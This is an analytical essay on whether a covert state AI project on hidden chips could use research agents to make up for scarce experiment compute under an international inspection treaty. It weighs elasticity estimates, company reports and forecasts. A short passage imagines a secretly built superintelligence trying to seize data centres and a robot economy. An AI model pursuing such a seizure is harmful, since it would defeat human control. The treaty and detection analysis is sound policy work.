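Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal measure of capability had kept rising at the same rate. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment.

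The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed a month later, when he called the use of AI to help build its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements could be true if AI is now doing work that would otherwise have needed more people, which keeps progress from slowing down but doesn't speed it up. Agents could also make releases more frequent without making each one a larger advance. Neither statement gives a measured effect on research speed, but the October report includes figures, so it deserves more weight.

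Evidence from other companies is also mixed. According to IFP, Anthropic's own benchmarks suggest that capability has been growing faster since its Mythos models, but Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Mythos may be too recent for a change to show in Epoch AI's data. A single better model can also look like a new trend for a few months.

Earlier accounts were mostly anecdotes. Toner and colleagues drew on a July 2025 workshop with people from frontier companies, government and universities. One machine-learning researcher said AI could do well-chosen tasks in 30 minutes that used to take hours. An employee of a frontier company had used AI to generate about a thousand training environments for future models, far more than one person could have made. The participants agreed that such use would grow but disagreed about whether it would accelerate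 progress much. They also doubted that new data would resolve this disagreement, because people with different views of how research works would interpret the same data differently.

An AI company's experience with research agents is an imperfect guide to what a covert project could gain from them, because the company compares the agents with research staff it already has. If the agents only match that staff, the company sees no speedup, but a state without such researchers would gain the equivalent of a research team. A company's report that agents haven't sped up its research is therefore less reassuring for treaty designers than it seems.

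However, agents at Google DeepMind completed only about 12% of code changes without a person steering or contributing. Some of the other changes may have needed only a brief instruction, so people did not necessarily do 88% of the work. But a covert project whose agents still needed regular guidance would have to recruit people who could give it, and intelligence services may be watching those people. By October 2026, agents could greatly reduce the number of specialists such a project needed, but the best public evidence does not suggest that they could replace them all.

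That may change within the time it takes to negotiate a treaty. IFP reports that the length of software tasks models can complete, measured by how long they take people, has doubled about every seven months. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI could fully automate their research by 2028. In a simple forecast by METR, which tests AI models, AI does over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. If those leaders are right, the negotiators of a treaty signed in 2028 would have to assume that a state could run its AI research with hidden chips and almost no researchers.

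## Whether more AI researchers can replace missing experiments

A few thousand modern chips could run more research agents than any AI company has human researchers, but they could run only a small fraction of a large company's trial training runs. The research route therefore depends on how well extra research labour can make up for missing experiment compute. Scher writes that the extent to which compute limits frontier research is "not publicly established". Published estimates differ so much that they support opposite conclusions about covert research.

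### A formula for research output

Economists use production functions to calculate how much a given mix of inputs produces. Most of this debate uses the following one:

*Y* = [*a* × *K*^*p* + (1 − *a*) × *L*^*p*]^(1/*p*).

Here *K* is experiment compute, *L* is research labour by people or agents, and *Y* is research output, roughly the speed at which algorithms improve. All three equal 1 at a starting point, such as a leading AI company today. The weight *a* is the importance of compute at that point, so if *a* is 0.5, 1% more compute helps as much as 1% more labour.

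The number *p* determines how easily compute and labour can replace each other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − *p*). Compute and labour are complements if the elasticity is below 1, so a shortage of one limits how much more of the other can help, and substitutes if it is above 1, so enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

Suppose that a covert project has a thirtieth of the company's experiment compute, a ratio that comes from the AI Futures Project's estimate for a covert project. Suppose also that it has 1,000 times the company's research labour and that *a* is 0.5. At an elasticity of 0.5, *p* is −1 and

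*Y* = 1 ÷ (0.5 × 30 + 0.5 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.07.

Research slows to 7% of the company's pace. The agents have far more ideas than they can test, so nearly all the extra labour is wasted. Doubling the compute would double the output, but adding agents would barely increase it.

At an elasticity of 2, *p* is 0.5 and

*Y* = (0.5 × √(1/30) + 0.5 × √1,000)² ≈ 250.

Research becomes about 250 times as fast, because the agents can do without most of the experiments. The formula would still give 250 if the project had no experiment compute. That can't be literally true of training methods, since someone has to train models to find out which methods work.

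| Elasticity | *p* | Output with a thirtieth of the compute and 1,000 times the labour | Highest output with unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1.6 | 34 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.8 | No limit |
| 2 | 0.5 | 250 | No limit |

A small increase in the elasticity, from 0.83 to 1, takes the project from slower than the company to almost six times as fast.

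The thousandfold increase in labour is a generous assumption. If the company has 1,000 researchers, the project needs the equivalent of a million. At the rate Nvidia reported for DeepSeek V4 Pro, running a million agents would take about 17,000 GB300 chips, although fewer chips would be enough if each agent did more work than a person.

### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of this elasticity for AI research. They assumed that each company picks the cheapest mix of compute and staff for the research it wants to do, so the elasticity can be estimated from how the mix changes with prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so if it can easily replace labour, companies should have bought a lot more compute per employee.

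The data are 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, based on estimates of headcount, pay, chip rental prices and compute. In the baseline specification, a 1% fall in the price of compute relative to pay was associated with a 2.58% rise in compute per employee, an elasticity of 2.58. At that elasticity, research in the example of the covert project would become about 320 times as fast.

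Whitfill and Wu's other specification replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments that a company can run, which they calculate by dividing its research compute by its training compute. As models grow, each experiment takes more compute, and its price has risen faster than pay. The share of spending that goes to staff has nevertheless fallen, which suggests that companies cannot replace the experiments with labour. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, a project with a thirtieth of the experiments produces a thirtieth of the output, however many agents it has.

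The number of near-frontier experiments a covert project can run depends on the size of the model it wants to train. If its final run will be 30 times smaller than the company's, it can run as many experiments near that size as the company can near its own. It would then be looking for methods that work at the smaller scale, and it could miss advances that depend on larger scale.

The data cannot show which specification is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. In Denain and Wu's accounts, by contrast, most of the compute went to work other than final training runs. An error in the ratio that stayed constant over time would not change the estimated elasticity, but if the true ratio changed over time, both estimates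 could be wrong. The estimate for near-frontier experiments suffers most, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of these experiments stayed constant for a decade, and the regression then has no variation in the input whose effect it is meant to estimate.

The baseline estimate is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices in another way, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They call their robustness results qualitatively similar, but an estimate of 0.89 would make researchers and experiments complements rather than substitutes. In the covert example, it would shrink the research speed-up from 320-fold to 1.3-fold. They also note that adding training compute to the regression changed the result, which should not have happened if the baseline were correct.

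Even perfect records from these companies would be weak evidence about a state with a fixed stock of hidden chips. The companies were all expanding, almost all of their research labour was human, and none of them had to cope with a thirtyfold loss of compute.

### The case for a weaker bottleneck

Sceptics of rapid automated progress borrowed figures from other industries before anyone had estimated the elasticity for AI. An elasticity of about 0.7, from a study of US manufacturing, implies that unlimited research labour would make AI research only about six times as fast if compute stayed fixed. Tom Davidson argues in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) that such figures exaggerate the compute bottleneck.

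He objects to the method because economists usually observe the ratio of labour to capital varying by only about a factor of two, while predictions about automated research extend the formula over several orders of magnitude. In the covert example, the ratio of labour to compute rises 30,000-fold. This is an equally good reason to distrust the sceptics' figures and an elasticity of 2.58.

Davidson also argues that abundant labour would change how researchers use compute. They could choose experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early, run smaller ones and optimise all the software involved. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of a smaller experiment. Artificial tasks, for example, revealed the benefit of Canon layers with a hundredth of the compute or less, and a project might make similar savings. But these savings are large only if results from small models carry over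 to big ones. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, calls this a key crux of the whole debate.

Such possibilities and conversations with AI researchers lead Davidson to judge it implausible that unlimited labour, with compute fixed, would speed up research less than tenfold. He also doubts that the maximum speed-up is below 30-fold. He therefore thinks *p* is most likely between −0.2 and 0. This range rests on judgement rather than measurement, and he concedes that a sceptic could accept a lower maximum.

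He also argues that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, likewise argue that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. The usual reply is that developers want to improve their largest models, and only experiments near that size count. Better algorithms don't increase how many of these experiments they can run, because developers use the gains to build more capable models.

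Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade without slowing progress. But this is evidence about the whole world, and a single company could have kept running the same number by expanding its research budget along with its training runs. Davidson's original point is stronger for a covert project than for a company. The project may only want to reach one forbidden capability, and if that target stays fixed, every efficiency gain reduces the compute its remaining experiments need.

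Existing estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not better or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one. But hidden chips mainly provide more copies of the same model. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's early GPT models. A covert project would get better researchers only by obtaining or training a better model.

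Finally, the production function treats research as limited by its weakest link, but a project needs only one method that uses little compute. Davidson adds that industries tend to find ways around a scarce input in the long run, and that fast-thinking agents might reorganise their work in days or weeks. Overall, he gives a 10% to 40% chance that better software alone will raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

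These arguments mostly concern a company that keeps all its chips. A bottleneck too weak to stop rapid progress at a large company could still hold back a covert project. At a *p* of −0.2, unlimited labour could make the company's research 32 times as fast, so the bottleneck would barely matter at first. A project with a thirtieth of the compute has a thirtieth of that limit, so its research could never be much faster than the company's original pace. With 1,000 times the labour, the project would reach about 0.6 times that pace, or 5.8 times at the other end of Davidson's range for *p*.

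### Diminishing returns to research

Even fast research does not guarantee a large efficiency gain, because each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Economists usually model this as

speed of improvement ∝ *Y*^λ × *S*^(1 − β),

where *S* is the efficiency of the best training methods so far. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The returns to research, *r*, are λ/β. If *r* is 1, doubling all the research ever done doubles efficiency. If *r* is 2, it quadruples efficiency.

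For example, suppose that λ and β are both 1 and that a company's training methods triple in efficiency each year while it keeps expanding its research. A tenfold gain then takes about two years. If the company stopped expanding, its methods would double in efficiency over the next year, and a tenfold gain would take about eight years. A covert project starting from the same methods would need about 14 years with 0.6 times the company's research output, or about 17 months with 5.8 times that output.

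These times would be shorter if the project's own discoveries let its chips run more agents. If labour were all that mattered, an *r* above 1 would make the acceleration self-sustaining, meaning that it would continue without more people or chips from outside. If *r* were below 1, each gain would produce less extra research than the next gain required, and progress would slow down.

Tadepalli collects published estimates of *r*, most of which are close to 1 or above it. Eth and Davidson give a range of 1 to 4. The central estimate is 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models. The language model figure comes from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, who measured effort by counting research papers. They warn that this count leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, such as the residual connections in language models, which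 came from computer vision.

Scarce experiment compute makes the condition harder to meet. If the elasticity is 1, research accelerates at fixed compute only if (1 − *a*) × *r* is above 1. Ho and Whitfill estimate from companies' spending that compute's weight, *a*, is about two thirds. That weight divides every estimate of *r* by three, which lowers their own figure for language models from 1.89 to 0.63. It would also reduce the covert project's output in the example from 5.8 to about 1.

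If the elasticity is below 1, fixed compute caps research output. Whitfill and Wu show that explosive growth would then require ideas to become easier to find as the field advances, which they consider implausible. But this cap could rise if experiments came to need less compute, as Davidson suggests. If better algorithms cut the compute needed per experiment as fast as the compute needed per agent, both inputs would grow together, and research would again accelerate whenever *r* was above 1.

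Two papers from autumn 2026 use newer data. In one, Tadepalli separates the efficiency of AI researchers from the share of research tasks they can do, and requires both to improve fast enough. The central estimate of the returns on efficiency is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress accelerated by itself in 49% of the simulations, but Tadepalli says this share is not a probability. The model deliberately leaves out experiment compute, so it is probably too optimistic for a project with few chips.

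*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates that the acceleration of AI progress would sustain itself if each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. It roughly estimates the gain since coding agents launched at 9% per point, though the figure appears to be rising.

A covert project could be dangerous even if its acceleration isn't self-sustaining. If agents found a tenfold efficiency gain and then made no further progress, the project could still use that gain in its final training run.

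### If only experiments matter

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) works out what happens if research labour makes no difference. It forecasts METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI model can complete with a given reliability. The paper assumes that the horizon depends on training compute and algorithmic efficiency. It also assumes that efficiency improves only through experiment compute, which rules out a self-sustaining acceleration from the start.

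In the long run, algorithms then improve at a rate proportional to the growth rate of experiment compute. If training compute grows at the same rate as experiment compute, the growth rate of the time horizon is also proportional to it, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth. When Whitfill and colleagues added human labour to the model, halving compute growth still reduced horizon growth by about 45%.

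They applied this to OpenAI's own projections, in which compute growth slows around 2028. Models would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the existing trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

As a test, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two open-weight families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the groups they compared. This supports the part of the model that links training compute to capability, but it does not test whether agents can replace experiments, because the comparison holds algorithms constant within each family.

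The forecast describes a gradual slowdown at a company whose compute is still growing, but a covert project's compute might not grow at all. Under this model, the project's algorithms would then keep improving, but more and more slowly, and adding agents would not help. If the model is right, inspectors can slow covert research by finding chips, even if they cannot stop a state from running capable agents.

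### Anthropic's survey and the dispute about it

One of Scher's sources on the compute bottleneck is Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. In a survey, technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But Anthropic concluded that its overall progress was less than twice as fast, because promising ideas still need compute-intensive tests at scale. It estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large, or about 40-fold.

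If progress depends on labour raised to a fixed power, Anthropic's estimate implies an exponent of only about 0.19, since 40^0.19 is about 2. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives labour a much larger effect, modelling algorithmic progress as labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. A genuine fourfold speed-up of all staff would then make algorithmic progress 2.15 times as fast. Redwood attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, so overall progress would be 1.75 times as fast. Doubling overall progress would take a labour speed-up of about 5.3, compared with 40 in Anthropic's estimate.

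With Redwood Research's exponents, covert research in the example runs about ten times as fast as the company's. With an exponent of 0.19 for labour and 0.81 for compute, it runs at less than a quarter of the company's pace. Redwood Research considers labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which gives a range of 0.7 to 45 times the company's pace. It trusts its formula only for labour increases of less than about 30-fold, and the increase in the example is a thousandfold.

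Redwood's calculation is also about people who work faster. A company whose employees work four times as fast gains much more than one with four times as many employees, because many steps in research must happen in sequence. Agents on hidden chips may be faster than people, but most of a thousandfold increase would have to come from running more of them. The tenfold figure is therefore probably too high for a covert project.

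The survey is weak evidence. Redwood points out that Anthropic published almost nothing about how it asked the question, and estimates the real speed-up of labour at about 1.55-fold. Anthropic reports that several early claims of major research contributions by the model turned out smaller than they first seemed. Growth on the company's own benchmarks rose to between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on the method, but Anthropic attributed the increase to human research after interviewing the people involved. Its later system card for Mythos 5 places that model's AI research ability on the expected trend and well below that of the company's human engineers.

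All of this evidence comes from companies that added AI labour while their compute was also growing, so it cannot separate the two effects. Ho and Whitfill recommend experiments instead. A laboratory could randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and measure how much each group discovers. An AI company could now do the same with agents, giving identical groups a full budget, a tenth of it or a thirtieth, and then testing the methods they find in larger runs. Only a few companies have enough compute for tests at frontier scale. Until one of them publishes such results, cautious treaty designers should allow for an elasticity of about 1. At that elasticity, a large number of agents could roughly make up for a thirtyfold shortage of experiment compute and might do several times better.

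## The AI Futures Project's estimate for a covert project

The AI Futures Project has combined an estimate of hidden chips with a model of how fast AI research would progress on them. The group estimates that, under the US-China deal it proposes, a covert project would have about a 10% chance of building AI as good as the top human experts before 2040 without being detected. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which a race between AI companies ends in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power.

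### The deal that the estimate assumes

In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) recommend that governments follow what they call Plan A. Under this plan, the United States and China move nearly all AI chips to data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. AI companies publish their research but keep their models' weights secret. The two governments gradually raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, then hold it from the mid-2030s at about the level of the top human experts. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

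Unlike MIRI's draft treaty, Plan A allows large training runs and AI research under inspection, so legal AI keeps improving and a covert project can copy published research.

### How many chips the project would have

The AI Futures Project estimates that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. It assumes that China diverts chips competently, starting a year before the deal, and that the United States competently carries out its side of Plan A.

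Other figures for the same project differ. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, by Thomas Larsen, gave the median as 1.5 million H100e. The reply was that this number does not yet account for detection. In one branch of the scenario, which follows a covert Chinese project, the AI Futures Project assumes about 500,000 H100e, compared with 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, says that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% hidden.

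| Figure | Share of 200 million H100e | H100e |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low end of the interval | 0.1% | 200,000 |
| Scenario branch | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Median before detection | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| High end of the interval | 1.4% | 2.8 million |
| Alexander's untracked share | 1.5% | 3 million |

The conversions are approximate because the world's stock would keep growing between early 2029 and the start of the deal. Alexander's 1.5% is slightly above the top of the interval, so it is closer to a bad case than a typical one. The branch may use a low number because a state that diverts more chips is more likely to get caught, so the projects that escape detection would be smaller on average.

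All these amounts exceed the 100,000 H100e that inspectors could not safely rule out today, mainly because the world has ten times as many chips in the scenario. That 100,000 H100e is 0.5% of today's stock, which is well inside the group's interval. If performance per watt keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, 500,000 H100e of chips made in 2028 would need only about 30 megawatts, which could be split among three sites, each at the limit of reliable detection.

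A covert project with 500,000 H100e could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in six days. It could easily repeat the largest runs of 2025, but the leading companies would be far beyond those by 2029. The AI Futures Project expects the covert project to have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The group's forecasts of AI progress come from its AI Futures Model. *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) traces the method back to forecasts that compared computers with the human brain. In 1988 Hans Moravec used the brain's estimated speed to predict human-level AI by 2010, and later changed the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a brain, and treated better algorithms as extra compute. Later models added AI's effect on the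 speed of AI research.

In the AI Futures Model, capability depends on effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency.

Software efficiency is the combined effect of all the efficiency gains so far.

Research raises software efficiency, and it requires experiment compute, coding labour and research taste. Coding labour, by people or agents, turns ideas into working experiments. Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from their results. The model first calculates how many experiments a project can complete from its compute and coding labour, using a production function like the one in the dispute over elasticity. It then multiplies by taste:

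research effort = research taste × experiments completed.

A shortage of compute limits what extra coding labour can achieve, but it does not limit research taste (the ability to judge which experiments to run) in the same way. If a project's taste doubles, each experiment yields twice as much, and research effort doubles on the same chips. A covert project whose models developed better taste could therefore speed up its research, even if a million extra agents would add almost nothing.

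Research raises software efficiency, so the project can train a more capable model on the same chips. That model has better research taste and writes code faster, which speeds up further research. With a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates only if taste improves fast enough to make up for diminishing returns.

Taste is also the input with the least evidence behind it. Researchers can count chips and time how fast an agent writes code, but they have no settled way to measure how much better one researcher is than another at choosing experiments. Agents at Google DeepMind needed a person's help with most code changes, which suggests that AI judgement still lagged behind AI coding in late 2026.

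### Why a year's work could take more than a decade

A reader of the scenario asked why the covert project moves so slowly. The deal takes full effect in 2030, when the leading companies are about a year from superintelligence. As the reader understood the branch, the covert project doesn't reach the level of top human experts until about 2043 and superintelligence until about 2044. The AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that the covert project has far less of it.

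The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in compute would make the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself, six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast algorithms are improving today.

If speed depends on compute raised to a fixed power, that power is about 0.78, since 10^0.78 is about 6. For a project with a thirtieth of the compute, the slowdown is then

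30^0.78 ≈ 14.

The ends of the interval give slowdowns of about 6x and 22x. At the central value, a year's work takes 14 years, which brings the project from 2030 to 2044, as in the reader's interpretation.

| Time a leading company would still have needed | 6 times slower | 14 times slower | 22 times slower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 1.5 years | 3.5 years | 5.5 years |
| 6 months | 3 years | 7 years | 11 years |
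| 1 year | 6 years | 14 years | 22 years |
| 2 years | 12 years | 28 years | 44 years |

This is an extrapolation from a tenfold cut to a thirtyfold one, and it leaves out published research that the project could copy, chip failures, and the chance that the project is discovered.

The result is also sensitive to the number of hidden chips. If the thirtyfold shortage describes the project with 500,000 H100e, a leading company had about 15 million. A project with 1.5 million would then need only about six years, and one with 3 million about three and a half. If the shortage instead describes the project with 1.5 million, the company had 45 million, and a project with 500,000 would need more than 30 years. With half of the world's 200 million H100e going to AI research, a leading company could conceivably have either number.

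Alexander says that hidden chips would take "somewhere north of a decade" to produce an intelligence explosion, and gives this as one reason to finish the deal's work within a decade or two. That time may not be consistent with Alexander's 1.5% of hidden compute, because a project that large would finish well within a decade on the first assumption and in about eight years on the second.

### What the 10% estimate includes

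The group gives three reasons for putting the chance of success as low as 10%. The project would be hard to hide, inspectors would be monitoring inference, which would make it difficult to use the best legal models for forbidden research, and the shortage of compute would slow the project down.

Slow research alone would probably not justify an estimate as low as 10%. A project with one year of work left would finish before 2040 if it were slowed less than tenfold, which is well within the range in the table. The estimate must therefore also rely on inspectors finding many of the projects that are fast enough.

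In the scenario, the two governments are very confident by 2040 that no covert project remains, because they have reliable lie detectors and AI systems that can audit an organisation without revealing its other secrets. Neither technology exists yet. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors would very likely find a project of 500,000 H100e even without these tools, but it is less sure of this. One member of the group thinks such lie detectors have about a two-thirds chance of working in a world that pauses AI at the level of top human experts. If they work, inspectors could ask officials whether a covert project exists, and detection would no longer depend on the number of chips or the size of the building.

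Readers also disagreed about whether either government would cheat. One argued that any country scared enough of AI to sign the deal would be too scared to break it. Another replied that either country would gain an advantage by having an AI more powerful than the agreed limit. If both think AI is very dangerous, they will agree on a lower limit and still be tempted to exceed it. The first reader answered that countries sometimes keep promises that are against their immediate interest.

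The group considers other failures more likely than a successful covert project. It puts the chance that the deal dissolves or seriously weakens before 2040 at about 50%.

AI Futures Project members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario, and they remain very uncertain. Their 10% estimate is a considered judgement supported by a model, and another group with the same evidence could reasonably reach a number several times higher or lower.

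### How capable AI is when the deal starts

The scenario's deal begins about a year before AI can take over all the coding at an AI company. The group thinks covert projects are much more worrying if the deal starts at that point or later, and less worrying if it starts well before.

One reason is how far the project is from its goal when the deal begins. In the central column of the table, a project that is a year away needs 14 years, while one that is three months away needs three and a half. Each month of delay in signing the deal therefore shortens the covert project by more than a year.

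The other reason is that a state can copy its best models onto hidden chips before the inspectors arrive. The more of the coding those models can do, the fewer programmers the project has to recruit and keep quiet.

A country that is behind when the deal begins might not stay behind for long. Plan A lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and one reader pointed out that a pause at today's level would let China legally develop models as good as the best American ones. If such a country began a covert project later, it could therefore start from the highest capability level the deal allows.

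The scenario leaves little room for delay. AI dominates the 2028 US presidential election, the new government chooses a strategy in 2029, and the inspection system is ready in 2030. If AI progressed a year faster than the scenario assumes and the political schedule stayed the same, the deal would start just when the group expects covert projects to become much more dangerous.

### What the project could learn from permitted research

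Plan A requires companies to publish their methods, so a covert project would get efficiency gains without using any compute on experiments. If published methods halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, five years of published methods would make up for a thirtyfold shortage of chips. At the threefold annual rate in MIRI's draft, this would take just over three years. The project could then train what a leading company could have trained before the deal. It would probably also learn which ideas had failed and could avoid testing them again.

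The group tries to limit this by having legal companies improve their models mainly with more compute, because covert projects can use published algorithms but not the legal companies' chips. Regulators would also steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of training tasks and software designed together with a particular chip. Another example is a method that helps only in runs far larger than a covert project could carry out, which is harmless to publish. The AI Futures Project's open questions include how to encourage such methods and how much a ban on large experiments would slow research.

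Publication alone might slow research, since companies could no longer profit from keeping a discovery secret. Some readers doubted this, arguing that companies would still benefit from being first and that openness might even attract more researchers, because researchers like to publish. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

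Regulation may not be able to contain algorithmic progress. In one reader's hypothetical, an Indian company publishes a vague paper on training data, and academics notice that its model seems smarter. The overworked American regulator takes weeks to raise the matter, and by then rival companies have copied the method. The reader expected such a system to slow algorithmic progress by at most a factor of two and to reward whoever bent the rules. If algorithms were improving threefold every year before the deal, slowing them to threefold every two years would still allow a 30-fold gain in a little over six years.

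That reader would rather limit chips, which governments can count. Tom Davidson similarly worries that Plan A fills the world with chips that someone could quickly switch to forbidden research if the deal collapsed. The AI Futures Project agrees that a version of the plan that limits compute instead of algorithms would be easier to enforce. But that version could help a covert project more than Plan A would, because the project would already have its chips and the algorithms it could copy would improve faster.

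The covert project could also steal a model instead of a method. By the mid-2030s, the legal models in Plan A are as good as the top human experts, so stealing one would give the project the capability that the 10% estimate refers to. Distillation from a legal model's outputs could provide part of that capability. In the scenario, the AI Futures Project assumes that the two countries soon become confident in their defences and resume building better models in January 2030, but they could stay paused if they were not confident. The group lists preventing weight theft and improving limits on distillation as subjects for further work.

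### Worn-out chips and a halt everywhere else

A project that lasts more than a decade has to keep its chips running. One reader thought chips mostly fail after about five years of use, and objected that a covert project would be badly hurt if it could not replace them. Replacements would be hard to get under Plan A because inspectors track new chips from the factory.

If every chip failed after five years, a 14-year project would run out of hardware before it was half finished. Even if only 10% of the remaining chips failed each year, the project would have 35% of its original chips left after ten years, and would have done only as much computing as the full stock could do in about six years. The five-year figure is one reader's impression, though, and companies often retire working chips because newer ones are cheaper to run. A state could also run its chips more gently to make them last.

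Another reader suggested that hidden compute might shrink for other reasons in a long pause: officials would change their minds or reveal the secret, owners would sell chips to buy-back programmes, and intelligence services would have more years to find the rest.

According to the AI Futures Project, a state with 100,000 hidden chips gains little advantage under Plan A, because legal AI is more advanced for most of the period. The same slow covert project could matter much more under a complete halt. The group imagines that by 2040 the covert project has made algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient, while talks on restarting legal AI are still stuck. The covert project is then a few years from fully automating AI research, and perhaps a few more from superintelligence.

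The reader who favoured limits on chips disagreed with this comparison. That reader wanted governments to dismantle the chip industry, and thought a covert AI would be less dangerous then because it would have few computers and robots to take over. To gain power, it would first have to build factories, which other countries would see and could bomb. Plan A produces vast data centres and a large robot economy that a secretly built superintelligence could try to seize. The reader also put the chance that espionage would expose a covert project at more than 70%. The AI Futures Project accepts that dismantling the industry could be as good as Plan A or better, and thinks it is not obvious how a covert project would fare under each.

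The two sides are partly talking about different dangers. A halt makes it easier for a slow project to take the lead, but leaves the project with less to use that lead on. The longer a treaty based on a halt lasted, the fewer hidden chips it could allow, unless inspectors were finding those chips or the chips were wearing out faster than algorithms improved.

### Could a new kind of AI need far less compute?

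The group assumes in its model that progress will continue through many improvements to roughly the present kind of AI. Critics think a covert project might find something fundamentally more efficient. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, has argued that researchers will find the approach that leads to human-level AI by experimenting with toy models. Once they find it, he expects that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence from scratch.

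The human brain is the main reason to take this seriously. One reader of the scenario put the brain's computing speed at 10^15 operations per second, about the peak speed of one H100, though estimates vary enormously. Twenty-five years at that speed comes to about 8 × 10^23 operations, less than the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. At 40% utilization, a project with 500,000 H100e could do that many in just over an hour. If someone found an algorithm that learned as efficiently as a person, a thirtyfold shortage of chips would hardly matter.

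The group replied that sudden improvements of this kind, which also work with much less compute than the frontier uses, have been rare. People have long thought about brain-like designs without success, which suggests that they are hard to find. The group would worry more if someone showed that Plan A greatly increased the search effort, and it acknowledged that advances in neuroscience might make a difference.

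The history of AI mostly supports this reply. The transformer is the best-known recent leap, and by the estimate MIRI's drafters use, it cut the compute needed about sevenfold, which is not enough to make up for a thirtyfold shortage. The much larger gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to it appears only in far bigger training runs. But people did nearly all the searching in the past. Under Plan A, millions of AI systems as good as top human experts would work on science, including medicine, so neuroscience would probably advance quickly and the results would be public. A covert project could also have its own AI agents search for new designs full time. These are reasons to expect more effort than in the past, and so a somewhat higher chance of a leap than the historical rate.

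Some critics want to keep such discoveries from spreading by making advanced AI research secret, as governments have done with nuclear weapons. American and Chinese officials could watch each other's laboratories, but publication would be forbidden. One of the scenario's authors was open to this if governments were willing, but worried that secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether an AI system is safe. Another reader objected that if officials from both countries learned of an extremely efficient algorithm, either government could use it on hidden chips without the other knowing.

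## A worked comparison with a covert pretraining run

The AI Futures Project's forecast depends on a detailed model of research progress. A simpler calculation can compare the two routes to breakout using three numbers: the compute of the training run to be matched, the compute used for covert research, and the efficiency gain from that research. The chip counts, research periods and gains below are illustrative, because nobody has measured how much efficiency a given amount of automated research would gain.

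### When research saves compute

Let *T* be the compute that the run would take with known methods, and *R* the compute spent on agents and experiments together. The research route costs *R* + *T*/*g*, so it saves compute only if the gain is large enough:

*g* > 1 ÷ (1 − *R*/*T*).

If research takes a fifth as much compute as the run, the gain has to exceed 1.25. If research takes as much compute as the run, no gain is large enough.

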